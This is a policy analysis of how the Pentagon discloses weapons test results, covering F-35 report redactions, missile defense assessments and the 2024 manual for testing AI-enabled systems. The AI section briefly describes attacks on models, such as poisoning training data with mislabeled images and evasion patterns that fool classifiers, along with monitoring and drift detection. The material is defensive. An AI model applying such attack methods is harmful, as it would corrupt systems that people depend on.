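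Congress closed the gap in December 2022. The law now also requires a second version when the report is in "controlled unclassified" form, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the U.S. Code. The second version must be one that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls".

The amended law would have allowed what the office did in January 2022, because the office did publish a version free of controls. Congress set no minimum for what the public version must contain and did not require the office to mark what it cut. The office nevertheless published its next annual report as a single public document, a change Inside Defense described as a reversal after criticism from lawmakers and the media.

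DOT&E's fiscal 2023 entry, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, also brought back the figures. It put the average availability of American F-35s at 51 percent. The full mission capable rate was 30 percent for the whole fleet, 48 percent for units that can deploy to combat, and 9 percent for the aircraft used in operational testing. The entry included tables of reliability against the requirements, and warned that the numbers made the aircraft look better than it was because many jets were flying with failed parts that had not yet been replaced.

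These figures are more useful to a rival than Grazier suggests, because a foreign air staff could use them to estimate how many combat aircraft were ready for every mission. The testing office also wrote that the services had received 628 aircraft and that slightly more than half of the fleet was in combat units. Combining those numbers with the figures above gives roughly 150 such aircraft at a typical moment in 2023. The office evidently decided that the public should have the figures anyway, two years after it had treated similar ones as too sensitive to print.

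### The classified report of February 2024

The same entry left out the most important verdicts on the F-35. The aircraft's initial operational tests, which the law requires before full production, ran from 2018 to September 2023. The last 64 trials took place in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator where pilots in realistic cockpits fight modern threats that test ranges can't reproduce. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies when those trials started. The office judged that testing would be adequate despite them, and promised to report the results early in 2024.

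It did so in February, in an entirely classified report of more than 200 pages. Capaccio reported in *F-35's capstone test report is stamped 'classified' by Pentagon* that even the covering letter to the Secretary and lawmakers was marked classified. Christie told him that this was unusual, and that until a few years earlier most of such a report would have been unclassified, with the sensitive material in a separate annex. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on March 12, though Lockheed Martin was already building jets at that rate.

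Congress had the report before the decision, but few people there could read it. The defense committees must receive exactly the Secretary's text, so they receive it at the same classification level. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* reports that, as a result, staff of some members of the Armed Services committees had not seen any version by October 2024, eight months after the office finished the report. Members who had read it could not publicly explain an objection without revealing classified conclusions.

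POGO requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records and lets agencies black out exempt passages. POGO received a heavily redacted copy and released it on November 21, 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024).

The released file is easy to mistake for a different report because it opens with the title page of an assessment of Block 4, the upgrade program that followed the initial tests. Pages from the report on the initial tests follow in scrambled order. Both belong to the February 2024 report. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 entry, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, describes the Block 4 assessment as an annex to that report.

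### What the redactors left legible

In the released copy, DOT&E (2024), the redactors mostly kept the method and removed the results.

| Subject | Legible | Blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on air defenses and ground targets | Number of trials planned and flown, ranges, weapon loads, factors that the testers varied | Success rates, losses on each side, explanations of the results |
| Defense against enemy aircraft | Date, place and forces for each flown trial | Outcomes |
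| Defense against cruise missiles | That limits on the trials prevented a full assessment | What some of those limits were |
| Cyberattack | Dates, places and teams for tests after 2020 | Findings |
| Overall conclusions | Nothing | All of them, with the table of contents and many page numbers |

The legible part describes the test method in more detail than any of the office's annual entries on the F-35. Testers planned 24 valid flying trials of combined attacks on air defenses and ground targets. After five months the office let them reduce the number to 20, and they needed 25 attempts to get 20 valid trials. The plan called for formations of four aircraft of one variant, but in 13 of the 20 trials too many jets were awaiting repairs or parts, so the testers flew with three aircraft or a mixture of variants.

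The office also accepted ten valid flying trials against enemy aircraft instead of 16. Only one included an opponent of the F-35's own generation, because there were not enough suitable aircraft to represent such opponents. The office wrote that the flying trials could therefore show only how the F-35 performs against older fighters. For newer opponents, the office had to rely on the simulator, whose results are blacked out.

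Testers could not fire live missiles at pilots during the flight tests, so software generated the missile warnings in the cockpit. The software assumed perfect tracking and issued warnings even when the radar was on standby. The office concluded that the simulated warnings were very probably much better than real ones would be in combat, and that this sometimes favored the F-35 in engagements. It could not say by how much, because checking would require live missiles.

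The redactors also left in a good deal that embarrassed the program:

- The gun could not hit its targets because of faults in its design and installation.
- The stealth coating and shape of every F-35A in the trials fell short of the standard for radar signature, as did those of four of the five F-35Bs.
- The equipment for a land deployment needed about twice as many transport flights as the requirement allowed.
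- The system for managing maintenance, ALIS, made the work harder.

The redactors appear to have left in maintenance and equipment problems and removed what happened in combat trials, a different rule from the one behind the January 2022 cuts. This doesn't fit the theory that officials redact mainly to avoid embarrassment. The redactors did keep a few weapon results, such as four F-35As each successfully dropping a laser-guided bomb on a stationary target.

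Because the redactors edited the original document instead of writing a new summary, readers can also see where material was removed. In places, a heading has no text under it, or a table's title remains without the table. For cruise missile defense, some descriptions of the limits are gone, but the office's rating of their impact, "Significant", remains. Outsiders can therefore see that the Pentagon approved full production of the fighter although one of its main missions had not been fully assessed.

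Headings can still reveal results, though. One in the section on simulator trials reads "Forensics of DEAD Mission Failure". DEAD stands for destruction of enemy air defenses, so a rival learns that at least some simulated attacks on missile sites failed, and that the testers thought the failures deserved their own section. A rival can also learn from the list of test factors that testers varied whether the target missile system's radar lay inside or outside the band that the F-35 can jam, because they expected this to affect the outcome. A description of method can thus point to a weakness even when every result is missing.

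The annex on Block 4 is even more candid about the testing process. The office wrote that the program's way of developing software was "not working as intended", and that a version in testing for more than two years had introduced faults into functions that used to work. It also recorded a lapse in oversight, in which testers collected data on the jet's upkeep from July 2022 to late October 2023 without an approved annual plan.

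The public version is strong evidence of rigor, but it was released only because a campaign group asked for it, nine months after the office finished the report and eight months after the production decision. It also omits the office's verdict on whether the F-35 is effective and suitable for combat. The office again left out the results on effectiveness in its fiscal 2024 entry.

POGO wants Congress to require that the conclusions on test adequacy and combat readiness always be unclassified, with the reasons kept secret if necessary. The office already publishes such conclusions about other weapons. An unexplained "not effective" would be more sensitive for the main American stealth fighter than for a radio or a truck, and it would also affect allies that have bought the jet. This concern is weaker for a conclusion about test adequacy, which reveals little about how well the aircraft fights.

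### The F-35 in the fiscal 2025 report

Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the fiscal 2024 report summarized years of figures on how often F-35s were ready to fly. The fiscal 2025 entry, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, omits them. The office wrote that the fleet's suitability continues to fall short of the services' expectations and referred readers to the previous report for the history. It gave no total of unresolved deficiencies and no current availability or failure rates, all kinds of figures it had marked as controlled in January 2022.

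The public version did disclose a lot about the testing. The program had planned three iterations of its latest software for the older avionics and needed at least 13. The software was due in the field in March 2023 and had not arrived by the end of September 2025. During the year testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. Six of the 17 were in the most serious category. The 17 are not comparable with the 845 unresolved faults of 2021, because they are one year's new reports on one software version.

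The testers had planned nine cybersecurity tests for the year but carried out three, mainly because the team had lost many of its staff. None of the services had made the required in-flight measurements of the jet's radar signature since the initial tests. This gap matters more after the 2024 report's finding on stealth. The office said it could not assess the new software's effectiveness because of too little testing.

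Outsiders have no restricted version of this entry to compare with the public one. The missing figures may have been cut deliberately or left out because the entry is shorter, and the entry has no note explaining why. Secrecy seems less likely, because auditors published the same kind of figures three months later. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026), released on June 11, reports that the share of time F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025, and the share of time they could fly all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent.

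### An audit withheld in full

Two weeks later, on June 25, 2026, GAO completed its other regular report on the F-35, which covers production and modernization. Congress has required this review since 2005, and GAO had published it every year. But Defense Department officials decided that this one contained CUI, and the public got only the title, "F-35 Joint Strike Fighter: Update on Production and Modernization Efforts". According to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20 years* (2026), Jon Ludwigson, the GAO director who supervised the work, said that none of the agency's reviews of weapons buying had been restricted this way before. The four defense committees in Congress still received the report.

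According to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*, the Pentagon did not identify the controlled information. The previous edition dealt largely with cost and delay. In 2024, for instance, Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft, all of them late, by an average of 238 days. Such figures would be of little use to an enemy pilot, although a section on modernization could describe abilities the jet does not yet have. Outsiders cannot judge whether the restriction is justified, because there is no redacted version. The 2022 amendment does not help, since it applies only to the testing office's annual report.

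Countries that fly or plan to buy the F-35 did not necessarily have more access to the audit than the public did. A British minister told Parliament in September that his department had not seen it (Allison, 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*), even though British testers serve on the joint team that conducts the F-35's operational tests. Pugliese (2026), in *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?*, reported in November that the defense department of Canada, which plans to buy the Block 4 version, would not say whether it had received a copy.

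## Missile defense: a classified assessment with a public chapter

Missile defense test results are among the most sensitive, because a country with nuclear missiles could use them to work out how many it needs to get some through. But the Pentagon has never treated the whole subject as secret. A provision of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2002, since amended, requires the Director of the testing office to judge every year how well the country's missile defenses work and whether the testing was adequate. For fiscal 2025, the office planned a classified assessment, due in February 2026, and published a 12-page chapter, DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, starting on page 273 of its public annual report.

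The system combines seven kinds of weapon with radars, satellites and a command network. Most of the weapons protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. Only Ground-based Midcourse Defense protects the United States itself from long-range missiles. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, it had 44 interceptors in 2021, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Each interceptor carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where the vehicle has to collide with the incoming warhead.

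### A sentence that rarely changes

The office gives no hit rate or probability of success for the homeland interceptors. In the fiscal 2025 chapter, it wrote that the system has "demonstrated the capability" to protect the country against "a small number" of missiles with ranges above 3,000 kilometers and "simple countermeasures", when all the supporting sensors are in use. Countermeasures, such as decoys or jamming, help a warhead get through.

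The office has used almost the same sentence since 2017, but earlier versions were weaker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Lather, Rinse, Repeat* (2013) collected the wording up to 2011. The 2013 wording is from Mostly Missile Defense's *The FY 2013 DOT&E Report and the GMD System* (2014), a blog post by the analyst George Lewis. The rest is from the office's own reports.

| Fiscal year | The office's wording | Flight tests |
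|---|---|---|
| 2004 | "should have some limited capability" against a North Korean missile | None that year |
| 2005 | "may have some inherent defensive capability" | Two interceptors failed to launch |
| 2007 | "a limited capability against a simple foreign threat" | Hit in September 2007 |
| 2009–11 | "a limited capability against a simple threat" | Hit in 2008, two misses in 2010 |
| 2013 | "a partial capability" against "small numbers" of simple missiles from North Korea or Iran | Miss in July 2013 |
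| 2016 | "a limited capability" against the same missiles | Hit in June 2014 |
| 2017 | "demonstrated capability" against "a small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures" | First hit on an intercontinental-class target, May 2017 |
| 2025 | The same, for ranges above 3,000 kilometers | Hits in 2019 and 2023, no interceptor launched in fiscal 2025 |

The 2017 change is the easiest to interpret because the office announced it. DOT&E's overview for that year, *Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)*, follows the new wording with the sentence "This assessment is upgraded from FY16." The cause is also public. On May 30, 2017, an interceptor hit an intercontinental-class target for the first time. *DoD Elevates Counter-ICBM Capacity Assessment* (Nicholas, 2017) reported the higher rating ten days later.

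Outsiders could easily read too much into it. CSIS's *DoD Report* carried the news under the heading "US Defense Against ICBMs Improved". The evidence had improved, but only by one hit on one target. The interceptor that made the hit was a new type, and only five of the roughly 40 interceptors in silos at the end of that September were of that type. In its 2017 entry on the interceptors, DOT&E also wrote that the agency had not yet done the ground testing needed for a quantitative evaluation.

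DOT&E made two other changes in its 2017 entry without announcing them. It no longer named North Korea and Iran, and it left out its 2016 statement that the interceptors' reliability and availability were "low". Readers cannot tell whether reliability had risen or the office had just stopped commenting on it.

Smaller changes in wording may mean nothing. Lewis objected to the word "demonstrated" in the 2013 report, because in missile defense it normally means that an intercept test has shown the capability. The system had never faced a target of intercontinental range, or more than one target at once. Two years earlier the office had written only that ground tests "suggest" a limited capability, and the one intercept attempt since then, in July 2013, had missed. The objection to the word is fair, but it is weaker as evidence of a change, because the Center's compilation shows "demonstrated"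 in the same 2011 report and as early as 2007. The office seems to have used the two verbs side by side. Its adjectives also varied. In March 2015 the office published an assessment with the phrase "partial capability", and in the same month its Director, Michael Gilmore, described the capability to a Senate subcommittee without any adjective.

Gilmore (2015) also explained why his assessments used a phrase instead of a number. They often had "subjective content", especially for the homeland system, because there were too few flight tests and too few proven simulations. He put numerical estimates in the classified sections where he could make them, but did not expect a rigorous one for the homeland interceptors until about 2020. In fiscal 2020, DOT&E still found the simulations insufficient to produce one. So for at least part of this period, even a senator cleared to read the classified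 sections would not have found a reliable figure for the homeland system.

A defined scale would be more informative to outsiders than an adjective, and the office has used such a scale. DOT&E's *2014 Assessment of the Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* (2015), a public report with classified appendices, rated the capability that testing had demonstrated for each weapon, from level 1 (a concept that exists only in analysis and laboratory work) to level 6 (a proven and sustained combat capability). Versions of Patriot, which defends small areas, were at level 6 against short- and medium-range missiles. The homeland interceptors were at level 3, which meant that flight tests had shown specific, limited capabilities and had served more to develop the weapons than to test them under realistic conditions. The office also called their test program only "partially adequate".

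That scale showed the public which weapons had better evidence behind them, but an enemy could not derive a hit rate from it. The fiscal 2025 chapter has no comparable scale.

### What the office admits about the testing

The chapter discloses much more about the tests than about the results. It lists 22 test events in fiscal 2025 and shows whether the office had approved the plan for each and whether its staff watched, which they did for five. None of the events involved launching a homeland interceptor. The closest was a June 2025 trial in which a new radar in Alaska tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile and the interceptor system simulated firing at it.

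Congress has asked for yearly flight tests of the interceptors, but the office called these "infeasible" in its fiscal 2020 entry. Interceptors for testing were limited, and the military also needed them in silos and as spares.

With so few flights, any overall judgment has to rest on simulations, so testers need evidence that the simulations are right. Accreditation is an official finding, preferably by people independent of the developer, that a model matches real data closely enough for its purpose. DOT&E reported the lack of accredited models as a continuing problem in fiscal 2007, and eighteen years later it still found "significant gaps". Nobody had validated the models of the debris that an intercept leaves in space, which can confuse the sensors guiding the next shot, and Patriot had no accredited model.

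The Missile Defense Agency, which develops most of the system and runs most of its tests, had also been building a detailed digital simulation of the whole system. The agency stopped funding the simulation in fiscal 2024 and had not resumed a year later. The office wrote that it cannot fully assess whether the system is effective without such a tool.

It admitted to several gaps in the threats as well:

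- Flight tests, ground tests and simulations have covered too few kinds of countermeasure and jamming, and too few sizes of attack.
- Rivals develop new missiles faster than the agency can build targets and models to represent them.
- The agency often designs a flight test to show off one new capability "rather than for operational realism".
- Nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against cyberattack in realistic conditions.

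Restricted access can get in the way of that last kind of test. In 2017, Army specialists began looking for cyber weaknesses in the interceptor system and discovered that the agency had put critical parts of the network off limits. The testing office had not known either. The office's public account of the restrictions is better evidence of its independence than any statement that the testing was rigorous.

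The report's appendix names only one refused test plan, the Missile Defense Agency's. In the appendix, the office attributes the refusal to a lack of resources for checking simulations, but in the chapter it cites a lack of resources for flight tests. These are probably the same problem, because simulations are checked against data from flights. The agency has since found money to replace one of the aging ships that collect this data, and part of the money to replace a second.

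In its fiscal 2024 chapter, DOT&E acknowledged that the system's simulations were "not adequate to conduct operational assessments". The next year's chapter omits that statement and the figure that over 90 percent of the models of weapons and sensors had accreditation for ground tests. It keeps the recommendation to accredit the models independently. DOT&E gave no reason for the cuts, and someone who read only the newer chapter would think the problem milder than someone who read both.

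Combat has now provided evidence that the tests did not. The chapter credits Patriot with "some capability" against the salvo Iran fired at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in June 2025. It has almost nothing on Patriot's use in Ukraine, because secrecy or bureaucracy has kept the Army's data from the Pentagon's own testing office as well as from the public.

### The agency's count of intercepts

The Missile Defense Agency does publish something close to a score. In December 2018 it counted 10 successful homeland intercepts in 18 attempts since 1999 (Missile Defense Agency, 2018). By August 2021 the count in its *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* was 12 in 19 (Missile Defense Agency, 2021). The only homeland intercept test in between was in March 2019, when the agency fired two interceptors in a salvo. It evidently counted that as two intercepts but one attempt.

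The record gives a cause for each failure. In one test the sensor's cooling system malfunctioned, in another a support arm in the silo did not retract, and in three the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. These explanations are useful evidence that the Missile Defense Agency investigates its failures. Its general verdict is not useful, because the wording stays the same whatever the results. In June 2012, after two misses in a row, the agency wrote that testing had given it "confidence in the basic design, effectiveness, and operational capability" of missile defense, and the same words appear in the 2018 and 2021 records.

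Critics cite a lower success rate. Senator Markey's office (2025) put it at 55 percent over 20 tests, citing a report by the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists. The gap comes more from scoring than from hidden facts. American Machinist reported the latest test, in December 2023, as the program's 13th intercept, which makes 13 of 20, or 65 percent, by the agency's method. Counting the 2019 salvo as one success lowers the total to 12. The remaining difference is a 2006 test. In *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, Grego (2025) explains that the agency scored it as a hit, while the testing office scored it as "no kill" because the interceptor struck only a glancing blow. Excluding that test leaves 11 of 20, or 55 percent.

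After the film *A House of Dynamite* showed two interceptors miss, the agency made the bolder claim, in an internal memo of October 2025, that its interceptors had a 100 percent accuracy rate "for more than a decade". This is true of the intercept tests since July 2013, but there have been only four. A system that worked half the time would pass four tests in a row about 6 percent of the time, and one that worked three-quarters of the time would do so about 32 percent of the time. The four successes are some evidence that the system has improved since its early years, but not that it never misses.

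### Were the tests scripted?

Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the number of hits matters less than the test conditions. She says every test has used a simple attack, without countermeasures that would really challenge the system, and about half still failed. She quotes Philip Coyle, a former Director of the testing office, who used to call the tests "scripted for success". Markey's letter lists the defenders' advantages as known targets, no realistic decoys and perfectly timed launches.

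The agency and its supporters reject this. After the 2017 intercept, its director, Vice Admiral James Syring, said the test was realistic and replicated a threat that worried the agency, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, described an earlier letter in which Henry Obering, a former director of the agency, disputed the charge that the tests were "essentially rigged". The outlet recommended his view partly because he knew the classified side of the tests. He may well have been right, but nobody without a clearance could check his claim.

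Gilmore, who was independent of the agency, took a position between the two. He told senators in 2015 that its plan was "defensible and rigorous", and that about one homeland test a year was a reasonable pace because engineers needed time to learn from each flight. Testing more often would require more skilled staff and facilities as well as more missiles. He also said that the oldest type of interceptor had failed its last flight test and should be tested again as soon as possible, because many were still in silos.

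The testing office has largely conceded the critics' point about realism. Its sentence about "a small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures" is close to the conclusion of the physicists, who wrote that the system can't be expected to deal reliably with more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. The two sides still disagree about how well the system would do even against such attacks, and about what counts as "simple".

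The public chapter cannot settle either question because it doesn't define a simple countermeasure or estimate the chance that one interceptor stops one missile. The target in the December 2023 test carried countermeasures, but their type is not public, according to The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*. Without that information, neither critics nor the agency can publicly show how hard the countermeasures were to defeat.

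The chapter has still helped critics identify overly optimistic claims. In July 2013 Syring told senators that a non-intercept flight test that January had given the agency "confidence and cautious optimism" about a repair. Six months later the testing office disclosed that the test had produced "several unexpected results", which the agency was still analyzing. Lewis knew of no earlier public sign of these results. Congress did not always get more information from the agency itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that auditors in 2014 found the Pentagon's required plan for fixing the interceptors lacked the detail lawmakers needed to judge it.

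### Did the admissions reassure anyone abroad?

No government appears to have reacted publicly to the chapter itself, and the documented reactions are to the defenses. Grego writes that Russia and China have worried about American missile defense for years and seem to be expanding or diversifying their nuclear arsenals in response, for example with Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile. During the same period, the testing office was publicly reporting that the homeland system could handle only a few simple missiles.

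That doesn't prove the admissions had no effect, since nobody knows what either country would have built without them. But they would plausibly reassure rivals very little. Nuclear forces take many years to build, so planners in Moscow or Beijing have to consider the defense the United States might have later. The same chapter includes plans for a new interceptor and for Golden Dome, a much larger national shield, so a rival could believe every admitted weakness and still expect the United States to fix it.

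## The 2024 Pentagon manual for testing AI

Missile defense testers can run only a few flight tests, but they can use physics to estimate results for conditions between those they tested, while AI testers have much less theory to rely on. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Department of Defense's testing office issued in December 2024, sets the rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It does not address what the public may see, but it requires testers and program managers to keep a long list of records, many of which could go into an unclassified summary.

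### Why AI is harder to test than a missile

Engineers write the decision rules of ordinary weapon software by hand, so a tester can trace a fault to a particular rule. Most current AI is built through machine learning instead. Developers give a program, called a model, many examples, and an automatic process adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers are good enough. A model that labels ships in aerial photographs contains no written description of a frigate, so testers can't check its reasoning by reading it.

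Training also involves chance, so the same photographs can produce a somewhat different model each time, and the manual tells testers to allow for this. A test result therefore applies only to the model tested, and a retrained version needs new evidence. Developers may retrain a model many times after troops start using it. Even if they don't, the conditions it works in may change.

The hardest problem is how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) compares models with aircraft. An aircraft's behavior mostly changes smoothly, and where it doesn't, as near the speed of sound, physics predicts the trouble. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where the trouble will occur, and failures can be scattered through ordinary conditions rather than at the extremes. A tiny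 change in the input can also change the answer sharply, and testers may be unable to reproduce the failure because they can't recreate the input exactly.

In standard test design, testers try selected conditions and estimate the results in between. The guidebook warns that this tends to make machine learning look more predictable than it is. It recommends measuring average performance with ordinary statistics and searching separately for the worst cases, using each result to choose the next test.

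A public list of test conditions gives weaker assurance about an AI system than about a missile. A missile that hits its target at 5 and 15 kilometers will probably hit it at 10, but a ship classifier that works in light rain and in heavy rain could fail in moderate rain with a low sun. Outsiders also need to know whether anyone searched for such failures.

### Four sets of data

The manual divides the data for building and judging a model into four sets.

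| Dataset | Use | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and adjust settings | Developers and testers |
| Test | Both groups measure what the finished model can and cannot do | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers judge how the model would perform in operations | Testers only |

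Developers can overstate a model's ability without cheating, so the independent set has to stay hidden from them. Suppose they build 20 versions of a ship classifier, each of which would label 80 percent of ships correctly in the long run, and test them all on the same 400 images. If the versions make their mistakes on different images, most will score between 76 and 84 percent by chance, and the best will probably score close to 84. Developers who report that score overstate the classifier's accuracy by about four points, because it would score about 80 percent on new images.

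The independent set must share no examples with the other three. Testers base it on existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for planning wars, and allow for faulty inputs. It must include examples that resemble the training data and others that do not, because the model will receive both. It can contain real data, synthetic data or both, and testers should enlarge it over time.

The guidebook describes a less demanding practice in which developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing and may reserve part of that for outside testers. An independent set made this way is hidden from developers, but it may come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training data, so a model could do well on it and still fail in new conditions.

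When a government says it tested a model on "unseen" data, it could mean either the test set or the independent set. The model was trained on neither, but its developers have seen the test set. Outsiders need to know which set was used, who collected it and how it differs from the training data.

The manual does give testers ways to measure that difference. They can judge whether a test was adequate partly by how varied the test data are compared with the training data and how closely the test data match real operations.

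The arrangement's weak point is that the program manager, working with the testers, must appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. Given program managers' incentives, an outsider would want to know who the agent is and whom the agent answers to.

### Data cards and model cards

A data card is a short document about a dataset. The guidebook recommends that it include the data's source, the purpose and date of collection, a description of the examples and their labels, every change developers made to the data, and any known limitations. For example, if a ship classifier's data card shows that most of the images came from two ports in summer, a tester knows to try other ports in winter.

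A model card describes a trained model's intended use, evaluation, and performance in various conditions. The manual requires both kinds of card in a program's test strategy. According to the guidebook, a detailed model card is a good sign about the contractor.

A data card mostly describes method, but a model card is meant to include benchmark results, so a military that published a full model card would disclose how well its system performed.

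### The model, the system and its users

The manual lists tests of the model on its own under "may include" and tests of the model inside the complete system under "must include", so an outsider can't assume that a program tested its model separately. Tests of the model alone can cover repeated training runs, errors that favor one kind of answer, and attacks. Sometimes testers can't run them because the government did not buy enough access to the contractor's software. The manual tells testers to help write contracts that secure access to models and training data.

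Developers often shrink a model to fit the smaller computer in a weapon or vehicle. This compression may alter the model's answers, so testers must consider its effects. They must also evaluate what happens when the system makes an error and record any emergent behavior, meaning unexpected actions that arise as the system's parts interact.

The manual requires "model metrics such as accuracy, precision, and recall", which are easy to misread. For example, a classifier might examine 1,000 ships, 10 of which are warships, flag 12 as warships, and be right about eight of those 12.

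- Accuracy is the share of all its answers that are correct. It made four false alarms and missed two warships, so its accuracy is 99.4 percent.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, eight of 12, or 67 percent.
- Recall is the share of real warships that it found, eight of 10, or 80 percent.

If 1 percent of cases should be flagged, a useless classifier that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate. A government that published only that figure would reveal little to an enemy but would mislead its citizens.

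A model can also score well without making the system useful. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical alarm whose maker earns incentives for detecting attacks. Training would then penalize missed attacks heavily and raise the false alarm rate, possibly until the alarm is useless on real missions. The think tank CNAS (2025) likewise warned that technical measures of a model may not correlate with its performance in operations.

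Testers then have to study whether the system's users can predict what it will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and act in time to prevent harm. Users will accept a ship classifier's mistakes if they trust it too much and ignore it if they trust it too little.

### Attacks on the model

The manual places attacks on AI under live-fire testing, which for a tank means firing real weapons at it. Testers must include several kinds of attack.

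Data poisoning is tampering with the data used to train, validate or test a model. An enemy might slip photographs of its frigates labeled as freighters into the training data, so that the finished model makes the same mistake.

Evasion causes a trained model to make errors. A ship's crew might paint a pattern on the deck that makes the classifier label the ship a fishing boat, though a human would not be fooled.

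Interrogation means questioning a system to get information out of it.

The term "extraction" is less clear. The manual's glossary defines it as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which would also describe ordinary analysis. Security researchers usually use it to mean recovering a model's training data, or copying the model itself, through repeated queries. A public statement that testers "attempted extraction" would need to define the word.

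Testers can automate much of the search for inputs that fool a model but, according to the guidebook, the tools rely on an accredited simulation. The missile defense program lacked one for Patriot.

### Monitoring for drift

An unchanged model can perform worse when new ship types appear, an enemy changes its camouflage, or commanders send the aircraft to a different sea. This loss of performance is called drift.

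The manual requires a monitoring plan and criteria for when changes will trigger more testing. Test organizations must make it possible to detect data drift promptly, and support ways of disengaging the system or returning it to an earlier version. The guidebook's usual method is to compare recent inputs with the data that developers used to build the model. This comparison works without labels for the new images and can reveal that conditions have changed, but measuring how far accuracy has fallen takes new labeled examples. The system must also record its inputs and outputs, which designers may see no operational reason to do.

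A related safeguard, runtime assurance, works during a mission. A program monitors the model and switches to a simpler, more dependable one when an input looks unfamiliar. Testers then have to check the monitor, the backup model and the switch to the backup, as well as the original model.

Pentagon practice lags behind its guidance, so a published requirement to monitor AI systems is poor evidence that monitoring happens. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October 2026, of officials on 10 military AI projects. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and GAO measured them against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not the manual.

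### What the manual leaves out

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known correct answers. It excludes generative AI, which writes text or creates images, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying sequences of actions and receiving rewards. The manual lists automated defensive weapons, electronic warfare and vehicle navigation among the uses of reinforcement learning. The testing office promised to update the manual when methods for testing the excluded kinds of AI mature.

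It had not done so by July 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual with its original date and no changes, and DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still included it among the office's five manuals.

Generative and reinforcement-learning systems fall under the general instruction on operational testing, which covers all the department's systems, but they lack the specific requirements on hidden datasets, cards and drift. By the second half of 2026 this was a large gap, because the military had language models on its classified networks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, argues that generative models change too often for a single test before fielding to be enough. It also notes that a Pentagon board can waive testing rules that are not in statute.

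Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, describes the department's March 2026 call to industry for software that could test any company's models and AI agents, simulate attacks on them, and compare people working with AI against people or AI working alone. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, vendors must also offer ways to create tests that developers cannot easily game, at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. The unclassified tests would be good candidates for publication, though companies could then train on the questions.

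In October 2026 the department issued contract guidance for language models, mainly to enforce an executive order on "unbiased AI". MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials buying these models may also request model documentation and, depending on the risk, information about training and evaluations. This gives weaker assurance than the manual because vendors supply the evidence about their own products.

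### The guidebooks and the 2024 frameworks

The manual is one of several documents on testing AI. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, explains that manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks describe how to do it.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published four frameworks seven months before the manual (CDAO, 2024). They cover the model, its fit with human users, its integration into a larger system, and operational testing. The manual takes much the same approach, but the frameworks go into more detail about users, with 13 topics such as workload, trust and training. They also warn against testing only with "golden" crews, specially picked operators who make a system look good.

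The February 2025 guidebook is for developmental testing, where engineers have more freedom to experiment. Its guidance on statistics and the reasons models fail is more useful than the manual's. Like the manual, it leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI and reinforcement learning to later editions.

The department followed in September with a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). It treats autonomy and AI as different subjects because autonomy means delegating a task to a machine, and AI is only one way to do that. The guidebook's policy section includes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, under which officials review such a weapon before development and again before fielding. At the second review, they must confirm that engineers can correct unintended behavior quickly.

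Some of the manual's requirements were ahead of the available methods. Testers must characterize emergent behavior, but the CDAO frameworks acknowledged that no ready-made measurements for it existed. Pentagon policy also requires accreditation of AI models and their data, yet as of February 2025 nobody had published a procedure for accrediting a machine-learning model. An outsider would therefore learn fairly little about what the testers did from the statement "Tested in accordance with DoD Manual 5000.101," and would need to see some of the records to judge their work.

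### Which records could a government publish?

The manual's paragraph on reporting only refers testers to the general rules, so a public summary of an AI test would have to draw on records that testers keep for other reasons. The table sorts the main records by the drawbacks of publishing them.

| Record | Publish? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Data card | In part | Dates and preparation steps reveal little, but an enemy could tamper with the named sources |
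| Model card | In part | The intended use is usually safe, but the results and limitations are performance |
| Method of building the independent test set | Yes | It shows how far the testers stood from the developers |
| The independent test set itself | No | Developers could train on it, and enemies could study it |
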